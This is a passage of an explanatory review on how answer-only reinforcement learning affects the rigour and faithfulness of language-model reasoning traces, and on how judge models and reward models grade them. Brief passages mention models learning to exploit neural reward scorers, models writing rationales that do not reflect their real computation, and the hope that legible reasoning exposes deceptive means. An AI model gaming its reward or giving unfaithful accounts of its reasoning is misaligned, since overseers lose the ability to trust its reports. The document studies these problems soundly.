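# Rating the rigour of chain-of-thought rationales, and what outcome-only reinforcement learning does to them

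## What is a rationale, and what does outcome-only reinforcement learning reward?

When a question requires reasoning, most current large language models write several lines or pages of it before stating an answer. This written reasoning is the model's rationale, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Many developers train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers and ignoring the rationale, and researchers disagree about whether this makes rationales more or less sound. The question is hard to settle because the answer alone doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that a correct answer does not imply a correct trace, so a person or another model has to read the reasoning and grade it.

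People want sound rationales partly because they often cannot check an answer without following the steps. Students also need the steps more than the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, noted that a teaching tool can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but that this filter misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. They also hoped that understandable reasoning would help people notice when a system was using deceptive or unethical means to get a good-looking result. However, they cautioned that the written reasoning does not necessarily represent the computation inside the network, so even a logically sound rationale can be a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

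### From base model to reinforcement learning

The developer first trains a base model by adjusting a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. A base model can continue a half-written maths solution because its training text contained many solutions, but the developer has not yet trained it to answer questions.

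Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the next step in most training recipes. The developer collects questions with good responses and trains the model to assign high probability to each token of those responses. For reasoning tasks, the responses contain worked solutions, so the model learns a way of reasoning as well as the answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 776,000 such examples in English and Chinese.

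In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. A scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For some years the reward usually came from a second network trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the later shift to rewards from a fixed function that checks the answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics the function compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and in programming it runs the code against tests.

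The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from a base model without supervised fine-tuning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rationales grew much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI decided against using neural networks to score answers or steps because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such scorers during long training runs, and retraining the scorers takes a lot of compute.

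Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, remains in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each of several specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, using reward models suited to each field.

### One GRPO update

"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response is going at each token. GRPO doesn't use this second network and instead compares each response with others to the same question.

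Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64, and the stored answer is 1/4. The training program samples a group of responses from the model, here eight. (DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question for R1-Zero, and *DeepSeekMath* reports 64.) The checker gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches and 0 if it does not. Say two of the eight are right. The program then computes an advantage for each response:

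advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, which is 0.433. A right response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

| Response | Rationale | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1.73 |
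| 2 | Strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Divides top and bottom by 16, then miscopies the 4 as a 5 | 1/5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 to 8 | Various mistakes | Other wrong answers | 0 | −0.58 each |

The false cancellation in response 2 is an example from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a response like this, with a correct answer and an unsound rationale, a flawed positive. They stress that answer-only rewards treat it exactly like a fully correct response.

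The last step changes the model. For every token in every response, the program works out which small change to the parameters would make that token more likely in that place. It multiplies the change by the advantage of the whole response and adds up the results:

update ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of response i | question and earlier tokens)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of response i and π is the probability the model assigns. Training raises the probability of a response's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

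The advantage in this formula carries no index for the token. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows from rewarding only the outcome: the decisive step, the preamble and the filler in a response all get identical credit. So the division by 16 in response 1 and the struck-out digits in response 2 get the same push upward. The reverse happens too. Response 3 reasons correctly until its last line, and training pushes down its good steps along with the bad one, a drawback that Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*

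Striking out shared digits fails on other fractions. It turns 12/24 into 1/4, so a response that used it on that question would get a negative advantage as long as some other response in the group was right. An answer-only reward can discourage a bad method only if the training set contains questions on which the method gives a wrong answer.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. A model that answers a question correctly every time gets no further correction on it, however poor some of the rationales are. The advantage of a right answer also grows as right answers become rarer. It is +2.65 when only one of the eight responses is right, but +0.38 for each right response when seven are. A lucky guess on a hard question is therefore reinforced more strongly than a careful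 solution to an easy one.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the quality of the steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards, in which a separate model scores each step. The scores are normalized across the whole group of responses, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. If a response has three steps with normalized scores of +1, +1 and −1, tokens in the first step get +1, those in the second get 0 and those in the third get −1. Credit therefore varies within the response, although a late mistake still lowers the advantage of earlier steps.

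Step scores are hard to get. One source is human raters. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and found that this kind of supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on MATH, a set of competition problems. The process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset.

Sampling can score individual steps with fewer resources. Singh and colleagues cut each response at five points, had the model complete it several times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of completions that ended correctly. Even with only four completions per cut, the completions made up 91% of all the tokens generated in training. On the same token budget, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got 50 updates with this reward and 584 with outcome-only GRPO, and its accuracy on MATH ended 14.3 percentage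 points lower with this reward. That accuracy covers only final answers, so it doesn't show what happened to the reasoning. The step scores are also a doubtful guide to soundness, because they estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it would score well because it makes the right answer, 1/4, almost certain.

### An early comparison

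Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process-based and outcome-based feedback in 2022, before GRPO existed. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their process-based method was supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions. For the outcome-based method, they showed a base model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with correct final answers, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. Unlike GRPO, this procedure discards wrong responses without training the model to make them less likely.

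They reported final-answer error, which is the share of test problems answered wrongly, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose rationale contains at least one wrong step. Human raters read 200 solutions per model to identify wrong steps.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based, from the prompted base model | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
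| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then outcome-based | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |

The low end of each range counts a mistake only if both raters marked it, and the high end counts it if either did.

The first two models got about the same share of answers right, but the outcome-trained one reached its correct answers through unsound reasoning nearly twice as often. In one solution, it had to work out how many face masks a character uses every two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

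The ranges overlap a good deal, and the two models differed in more than their reward, since only the fine-tuned one had learned from thousands of human solutions. The third row comes closer to isolating what outcome-based training does to a model that already reasons fairly well. In that row, trace error rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment is evidence that rewarding answers teaches sound steps less well than imitation does, but it is weaker evidence that rewarding answers damages sound steps a model has already learned.

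Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that a reward model trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). When they used this model instead of the answer check as the source of reward for the prompted base model, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the reward model choosing among 96 samples in both cases. They suspected that spotting a bad step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They also warned that mathematics is a favourable case, because wrong steps there usually lead to a wrong answer, whereas in other fields bad behaviour may help a model get a high rating.

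### Pass@K

Most studies of outcome-only training report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the correct answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, estimate it from a larger sample of G responses, C of them correct:

Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the G − C wrong responses) / (ways to choose K of all G)

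For the group of eight with two right answers, Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 0.25. Pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 0.46, and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Researchers use large values of K to test whether a model can solve a problem given enough attempts.

At large K, lucky guesses can inflate Pass@K. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues, who sample up to 1,024 responses per problem, therefore also report CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its answer is correct and a second model judges its rationale correct. Memorization can also inflate Pass@K when there is contamination, meaning that the model was already exposed to problems, or their answers, that developers later use to train or test it.

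## What makes a rationale rigorous, and how can a correct answer rest on a flawed one?

A model's CoT-Pass@K score depends on what the judge counts as a "correct" rationale. Researchers use "rigour" and "soundness" to mean several properties, and a rationale can have some without the others. Lee and Hockenmaier sorted the criteria in published work into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

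### Groundedness, validity, coherence and utility

Suppose Ana buys four packs of pens at £3 each and one notebook at £5, and the question is how much she pays. A sound rationale needs two steps: the pens cost 4 × £3 = £12, and the total is £12 + £5 = £17. Each row of the table gives a property and a step that lacks it.

| Property | What it requires of a step | A step that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
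| Groundedness | It agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it | "A pack of pens costs £2" |
| Validity | It follows from the question and the earlier steps without error | "4 × 3 = 14" |
| Coherence | Earlier steps have already supplied what it relies on | "Now add the 12 to the 5", when no earlier step has produced a 12 |
| Utility | It helps to reach the right answer | "The notebook costs £2 more than a pack of pens" |

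If the model misreads the price as £2 and then writes 4 × 2 = £8, the price is ungrounded but the multiplication is valid, because it follows from the previous step. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that says Albert Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the date as 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76.

Definitions of validity vary in strictness. For factual and commonsense questions, researchers usually call a step valid if the earlier steps entail it. In mathematics, they more often call a step valid if it contains no mistake. Under some scoring methods, a step only has to avoid contradicting the earlier steps. A sudden jump to the right answer would pass that test because it contradicts no earlier step, but it would fail the entailment test.

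Coherence is different from validity, though many papers treat it as a kind of validity. If we delete the first step of the pens rationale, the second step adds an unexplained 12. The addition is still valid, because a reader can work out the 12 from the question, but the rationale is no longer coherent. Shuffling the steps of a good rationale has the same effect.

Coherence is the most subjective of the four properties because how much a writer has to spell out depends on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a set of science explanations in which one research team marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary and another team did not. Human ratings of coherence may also vary little when the writing is good. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists grade solutions by recent models. In a pilot, the graders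 gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, and the team dropped the rating from the main study because it carried almost no information.

Utility also has two common meanings. The first is progress along a known solution. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, a step has utility if it belongs to a sequence that works. The second is the probability of reaching the right answer from that step, which can be high even for an invalid step such as striking out the sixes. A valid step, such as the remark about the price of the notebook, can also have no utility.

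### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a rationale. Faithfulness is whether the rationale reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most papers instead use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to groundedness and validity. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied context, uses the word this way. Of the rationales it found to have at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Some models had used a memorized fact in place of the context, and others had made a mistake and then corrected it. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to the model's own process.

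The fraction 16/64 shows that faithfulness and validity are separate. If a model gets 1/4 by striking out the sixes and writes that it did so, its rationale is faithful but invalid. If it remembers that 16/64 is 1/4 and then writes out a division by 16 that played no part in the answer, its rationale is valid but unfaithful. A reader who sees only the text could judge whether each rationale is valid, but not whether it is faithful.

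Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too. If the answer stays the same after many such changes, the rationale is weak evidence about how the model reached it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the rationale. The rationale may then contain enough information to determine the answer even though the model did not need the rationale to produce it.

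There is some evidence that reasoning steps can be valid but unfaithful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimates the probability that a model has settled on its answer as it writes. Some logically valid steps came after the model had apparently settled. In a response by Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the probability of the answer jumped from 0.12 to 0.67 between two steps while the text described a routine substitution. These findings depend on how well the estimate, which the paper calls a proxy, tracks the model's internal state.

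Even when a rationale is legible, readers may be unable to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut rationales after every step and sampled 50 continuations from each cut. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it used similar words to question the coordinates of point A, but this time it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that read only the text identified such steps better than a simple baseline, but well below the limit set by noise in the estimates. Training a judge for the task helped a great deal on responses with wrong answers but much less on those with right answers, which makes it less useful for finding flawed positives. However, the experiment measured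 how much each step affected the chance of reaching the final answer, and a step can affect that chance without accurately recording the model's computation.

A rationale can help a model answer correctly even when it isn't legible. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. For some models, they scrambled the first 30% of sentences in every training rationale into a random string of tokens. These models learned to write scrambled openings, and none of their rationales passed the program's check. They still answered 75% of the hardest problems in the training range correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a rationale.

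Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on readable rationales that belonged to other problems. These models got 82% of answers right across the training range, compared with 88% for the model that wrote no rationale, so the borrowed text seems to have contributed nothing.

Legibility and faithfulness may still tend to rise together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised a legibility score by an average of 1.5 points over the base model, while training for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1 points.

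### Six kinds of flawed positive

Mang and colleagues classified the ways a model can produce a flawed positive, a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning. They collected 680 responses from Qwen3-4B-Base after outcome-only reinforcement learning, four to each of 170 competition and textbook-style problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the responses with reference solutions, reported errors, explained how the answer was still correct, and drafted a set of categories. Four doctoral students then decided whether each response was a flawed positive and put it in a category, or marked it "Other" and explained why. The team used those explanations to revise the categories and discarded five problems that the students could not judge reliably.

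| Category | Example from the paper | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution is x = 2, so no harm follows | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After several confused steps, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
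| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the triangle of maximum area happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The 16/64 example shows what makes a coincidence. Write the fraction as (10a + b)/(10b + c), where a, b and c are digits and b is the digit that both numbers share. Striking out b leaves a/c. The two fractions are equal only if

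10ab = c(9a + b)

For 16/64, a is 1, b is 6 and c is 4, so both sides equal 60. For 12/24, the left side is 20 and the right side is 44, so the method fails. Apart from fractions such as 22/22, only four of this form satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The rationale fails only on validity. It is grounded because it uses the right numbers from the question, legible because a child could follow it, and useful because it leads to the correct answer.

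Longer solutions can hide the same kind of luck. One problem required undoing a three-part geometric transformation six times to find a starting point. The response counted each part as a complete application, so it undid the whole transformation only twice. The answer was still correct because applying this transformation twice returns every point to where it began, so undoing it two or six times gives the same point. In another case, a wrong derivation gave a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both.

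A single response can fall into several categories. Asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model made two failed guesses, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It checked the pair only for n = 1 but called it a solution for every n, which is an inductive overgeneralization. Near the end it miscalculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this did not change the answer.

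Some of these flaws are much worse than others. When a model generalizes from three cases, forgets to rule out zero or assumes a symmetrical triangle, the claim is often true and a careful writer could supply the missing argument. These three categories account for 73 of the 131 flaws in the table. No extra step could repair the cancelled sixes, because the method is wrong. A miracle step contains no argument to repair, and Mang and colleagues suspect that the model has often recalled the answer. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked zero and all of them for the cancelled sixes, but both flaws get the same yes-or-no label.

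The counts come from one small model working on mathematics problems. Gemini's draft may also have influenced which categories the annotators saw, although they could add others.

### How common are flawed positives?

In the same paper, Mang and colleagues compared human labels with those of a judge model. The human annotators found unsound rationales behind 152 of this 4-billion-parameter model's 403 correct answers, a rough rate of 38%.

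They also tested stronger models on a deliberately difficult set of 32 questions. The small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but every correct answer had a flawed rationale. Each stronger model answered each question once, and human annotators read the responses. GPT-5 had flawed rationales for 4 of its 29 correct answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8 of 27 (30%), Claude 4 Sonnet for 11 of 26 (42%) and o4-mini for 12 of 25 (48%).

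The percentages do not estimate how often these models write flawed rationales on ordinary problems, because the team chose questions on which a weaker model had gone wrong in this way. The samples are also so small that a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's rate runs from about 5% to 31%. The annotators noted that o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its count. The results do show that larger models also produced flawed positives. On one question, which placed four points on a line without giving their order, all the models overlooked some of the possible orders.

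Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether sampling more responses eliminates correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. They sampled up to 256 responses per problem from Llama 3 models and mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5 models, and in most tests had a reward model choose the best one. Annotators then checked the chosen responses for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, both when only the final answer had to be correct and when the reasoning also had to be sound, but the gap between the two measures remained. The share of flawed positives was also higher on harder problems.

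Larger models did not always have a lower rate of flawed positives. On AIME problems, Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mainly because Llama skipped steps and made more logical errors. One of its solutions has seven titled steps that refer to a formula, its simplification and the calculation of a ratio. The solution never gives a formula, but its final answer, 245, is correct.

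Wang and colleagues found that flawed positives inflated Pass@K more than the other measures they compared. They did not test models trained to write long chains of thought, so the effect may differ in size for current systems. Their standard also left room for judgement. Annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, yet one published example of a flawed positive is a calculation that gave 3.318 instead of 3.847, when the problem needed only the whole-number part, 3.

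Newer studies put the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning anywhere from about 1% to 69%. The highest figure comes from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which analysed 10,734 rationales from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on an automatic scale. The models are old and small, and a different cutoff would give a different percentage.

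Puduppully and colleagues didn't need human or model judges because their checking program had a record of every quantity in each problem and how it depended on the others. They trained a model with 124 million parameters only on valid rationales for problems of up to 15 operations. Of the model's correct answers, 0.5% had invalid rationales on 15-operation problems, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid rationales at 23 operations contained no arithmetic mistake or undefined symbol. The program found them invalid only by comparing them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

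This is good evidence that validity can decline on unfamiliar problems even when a model has been given only valid examples. The percentages may not apply to other tasks. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would have been right about 15% of the time, so a wrong derivation could easily produce the right answer. The team also warned against extrapolating from such small models to frontier systems.

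Yeadon and colleagues provide the best recent figures for strong models. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and left out multiple-choice items to make guessing harder. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained at least one false statement.

The team then looked at how each of the 24 errors affected the argument. Eight occurred in an exploratory passage or were corrected before the conclusion. Seven were in side remarks, and another seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect what the question asked for. Only two solutions, 1.3% of the correct ones, had no valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers its resonance frequency. The model answered "down"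 because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. In the other, the model counted energy-like values below 14 and wrongly treated two of them as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a rationale depend on each other, likewise found that models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. It also suggests that multiple-choice questions make it easier to recover the right answer after a mistake, because there are few options.

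Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements as errors, but not plausible claims made without proof. Under that rule, many of the neglected preconditions and unverified assumptions in Mang and colleagues' table would not count as errors. The drop from 38% to 16% or 1.3% may therefore partly reflect the narrower definition of an error, not only progress between model generations. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists and a pair of debating models labelled the solutions separately and agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. The lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The models also wrote these solutions as numbered steps on request, and such write-ups may contain fewer errors than the reasoning a model produces while looking for the answer.

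## How do judge models and other scorers rate a rationale?

Few teams can pay physicists or doctoral students to read every rationale, so most studies use automatic scorers. The most common is a judge model, which receives a rationale and instructions for rating it. Other scorers are smaller networks that output a number, or programs that apply fixed rules.

A solution with an inductive overgeneralization, one of Mang and colleagues' six kinds of flaw, shows how the methods differ. The question is whether n² + n is even for every positive whole number n, and a model writes:

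1. For n = 1, n² + n = 2, which is even.
2. For n = 2, n² + n = 6, which is even.
3. For n = 3, n² + n = 12, which is even.
4. Therefore n² + n is always even.

The answer and the arithmetic are correct, but three cases cannot prove a claim about every number. The same reasoning would show that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because it gives 43, 47 and 53 for n = 1, 2 and 3. It stays prime up to n = 39, but n = 40 gives 41 × 41. A sound solution needs a reason that covers every n, for example that n² + n equals n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

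The last column of the table gives what each method's rules imply for this solution. These are not experimental results.

| Method | Output | Verdict on the n² + n solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rating several qualities | Numbers, such as 0 to 100 | Should lose marks for completeness, but the scores do not locate the gap |
| Finding the first wrong step | A step number or "no error" | Step 4, if missing justification counts as an error |
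| Checklist for the problem | Points for each item | Loses points if the checklist asks for a general argument |
| Comparison with another response | The better of the two | Should lose to a proof, but can beat a worse solution |
| Argument structure | A number from 0 to 1 | Gap missed; scores 0.90 |
| Entailment model | Whether earlier text implies a step | Should reject step 4 |
| Formal proof checking | Accept or reject | Rejects step 4, if the translation keeps the gap |

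### What the judge sees and what it returns

A reference answer or solution makes a judge's task easier. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to mark the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions to maths problems. Even annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. But a reference also reveals that the conclusion is right. A judge given the fact that n² + n is always even may treat step 4 as a harmless shortcut.

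Some teams therefore hide the model's final answer from the judge. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the question, the answer options and the correct answer, but removed the model's final answer from the rationale to avoid bias. The rest of the rationale may still reveal that answer. If the solution above ended with a separate line reading "Answer: yes", deleting that line would leave the same conclusion in step 4.

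Judges also differ in what they rate. Lee and Hockenmaier describe judges that give a verdict on the whole rationale, locate the first wrong step, or assess one step given the question and everything before it. The last two kinds require a rule for dividing the text into steps. The simplest rule is to split at line breaks, but some models break lines after every fragment and others put several inferences in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide every solution into logically complete steps. This altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team discarded any whose final answer had changed.

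A judge model may output a yes-or-no verdict, a score, or a tag for the type of logical error. Because its output can vary between runs, researchers often ask it several times. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight verdicts from each openly available model. Voting suits verdicts that are step numbers, because averaging step 2 and step 4 would give step 3, which the judge never chose. Studies that use CoT-Pass@K also combine repeated verdicts.

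Researchers usually report numerical scores as an average. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, used three judge models to compare rationales from Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. Each judge rated answers to 100 questions eight times, scoring factuality, validity, coherence and utility from 1 to 5. For the model before this training, GPT-5.2 gave an average coherence score of 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3.16. Training raised coherence by only 0.04 to 0.10, much less than the difference between these two judges, so it makes sense to compare two models' scores only if the same judge rated both.

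The standard deviation over the eight runs was at most 0.05. This measures only how consistent a judge is, so a judge that missed the gap in step 4 in all eight runs would have a standard deviation of zero. It also leaves out the uncertainty from testing only 100 questions.

### Scores for several qualities

Romanou and colleagues mainly studied how typos and other small changes to a question affect a model's answers. To find out whether the changes also damaged its reasoning, they had GPT-5 Thinking rate rationales that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for multiple-choice questions. The judge gave four scores from 0 to 100:

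- **Logical coherence:** each step follows from the previous one, without fallacies or contradictions.
- **Step completeness:** the rationale includes every necessary intermediate step.
- **Clarity:** the text is well organized and easy to follow.
- **Answer justification:** the reasoning supports the chosen answer and, where relevant, rules out the others.

The prompt describes a low, middle and high band for each score. A completeness score of 30 or less, for instance, means major steps are missing or the rationale jumps to its conclusion. The judge then adds an overall quality score and a short explanation. Its instructions are to rate only the reasoning and ignore whether the answer is right.

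By these definitions, the n² + n solution should score high on clarity and low on completeness and justification. But the judge's scores hardly distinguished the four qualities. Every pair of scores correlated at 0.9 or more, so Romanou and colleagues analysed only the overall score.

The judge may have formed one general impression and based all four scores on it, or the qualities may have gone together in these rationales. Claude answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and the average overall score was about 89. If most rationales were good in every respect and a few were bad in every respect, even a careful judge's scores would be highly correlated. Having the judge score rationales written to be clear but incomplete would distinguish between the two explanations.

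The overall score fell by two to three points when the questions contained typos or similar changes, and it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Romanou and colleagues take this link with accuracy as a sign that the score is meaningful. However, the prompt included the correct answer, so the judge could have marked down rationales that led to a different option, despite its instructions. The link also doesn't show that the score can detect flawed positives, which would require it to separate good reasoning from bad among correct answers.

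### Finding the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, a scorer must give the number of the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. The next step uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the sign should change, and this leads to 28 instead of 152. The scorer should give the number of the step with the false identity.

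The task stops at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution calculates x = 2 when x is 3 and then does flawless algebra with the 2, annotators could reasonably call the algebra either right or wrong.

Annotators could mark a step as wrong for a mathematical, logical or conceptual error, or for leaving out a justification that the argument needs. By the last criterion, step 4 of the n² + n solution is the first wrong step. Annotators need judgement to assign a missing argument to the step that depends on it, and experts often disagreed about where the errors were. On the hardest problems, from the Omni-MATH collection, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions that the team kept. Overall, the team discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed.

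The benchmark's score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with accuracy on sound ones (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that always answered "no error" would have a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 would be 0. A judge that located half the errors and accepted 90% of the sound solutions would have an F1 of 0.64.

Besides prompting a general language model to do this task, researchers use process reward models, which are usually language models with a small extra layer that scores each step. To locate an error, the user sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. For some of the models they tested, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on grade-school problems.

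Whether a process reward model would catch the gap in step 4 depends on its training labels. Some developers label each step by sampling completions from it and taking the share that reach the right answer, much as Singh and colleagues did. Every step, including step 4, then gets a label close to 1, because a model that has written steps 1 to 3 will nearly always go on to say that n² + n is even, and step 4 already says so. Zheng and colleagues found that such labels are least reliable on hard problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

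Human labels can record the gap. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on the step judgments released by Lightman and colleagues. Its average F1 was 56.5%, compared with 31.5% for Math-Shepherd, which learned from completions. The two models also differed in other ways, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reaches a similar conclusion from models trained under a shared set-up. In that paper, a model trained on automatic labels had a very low F1, and step annotations remained important. Human labels can still be too coarse. Lightman's raters could give a step a middle label between right and wrong, and Zheng and colleagues counted that label as right. If a rater gave step 4 the middle label because it seemed questionable, the model would have been trained to accept it.

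A first-error score doesn't measure how serious the error is. It would mark a solution as wrong for a slip that the model later corrected, and it would not count a worse error further on.

### Checklists for a single problem

A judge model is more likely to detect a missing argument if its instructions specify what the argument should contain. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Lee, On and colleagues built a collection of such instructions, LEGIT, from 24,406 Korean court judgments. The model being tested must predict a court's order from the facts of a case, and the rubric for judging its reasoning comes from the issues the court considered.

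In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurance company for payment after a death. The company must pay if the contract covers the death, and the contract covers only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would count as external, for example, but an existing illness would not. A language model arranges these issues in a tree, with the claim at the top and the questions the claim depends on below. Each entry in the tree records the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The team inspected and corrected the 300 trees used for testing.

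The judge then decides whether the response mentions each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. With N issues below the top of the tree, the score out of 10 is:

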